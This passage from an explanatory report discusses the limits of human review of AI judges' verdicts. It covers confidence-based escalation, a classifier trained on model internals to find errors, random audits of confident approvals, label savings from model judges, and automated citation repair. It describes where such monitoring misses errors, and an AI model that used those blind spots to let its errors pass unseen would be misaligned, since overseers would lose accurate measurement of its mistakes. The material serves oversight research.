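A team that can review only 500 of the 10,000 verdicts can't follow any of these escalation rules in full. If 12.3% of the verdicts are wrong, as in the DeepMind experiment, there are 1,230 errors. Even if a perfect confidence score ranked every error first, the team would see only 500 of them, or 41%, and it would see fewer with a real score.

When people can review only a few cases, a confidence score needs to work well only among those cases. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, therefore compared how many errors different scores found when people could review 5% of answers. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of open models solving mathematics problems. It found between 1.3 and 22.5 percentage points more of the errors than the models' own verdict probabilities did. But it worked less well on a set of problems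 it wasn't trained on, and most outside overseers can't see the internal activity of a company's model.

Random audits and escalation draw on the same reviewer hours. In the DeepMind experiment, a sentence below the confidence threshold was about five times as likely to be wrong as one above it, so an hour spent checking uncertain sentences would have found about five times as many errors as an hour spent on confident ones. But if reviewers spent every hour on uncertain sentences, nobody would measure the other 125 errors, which were in sentences above the threshold. A small, fixed share of the hours for random audits is enough to detect a high error rate among confident approvals, though not a very low one.

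Automatic judges don't necessarily reduce the labeling needed for such measurements. Choi and colleagues compared checking answers directly with using the same human labels to correct for a model judge's error rates. The judge saved labels in only six of 56 pairings of judge and model on the written exam questions, and in none on questions with images.

A checker can also try to repair a citation before passing it to a person. When the system by Goo and colleagues flags a citation, it searches the other retrieved passages for one that supports the claim. In a test where a supporting passage existed, a simple keyword search ranked it first 69% of the time. But in real answers, most claims that deserved a flag had no support in any of the passages. The system then leaves the sentence in place and marks it as unverified, so the reader has to check it if no reviewer has time.
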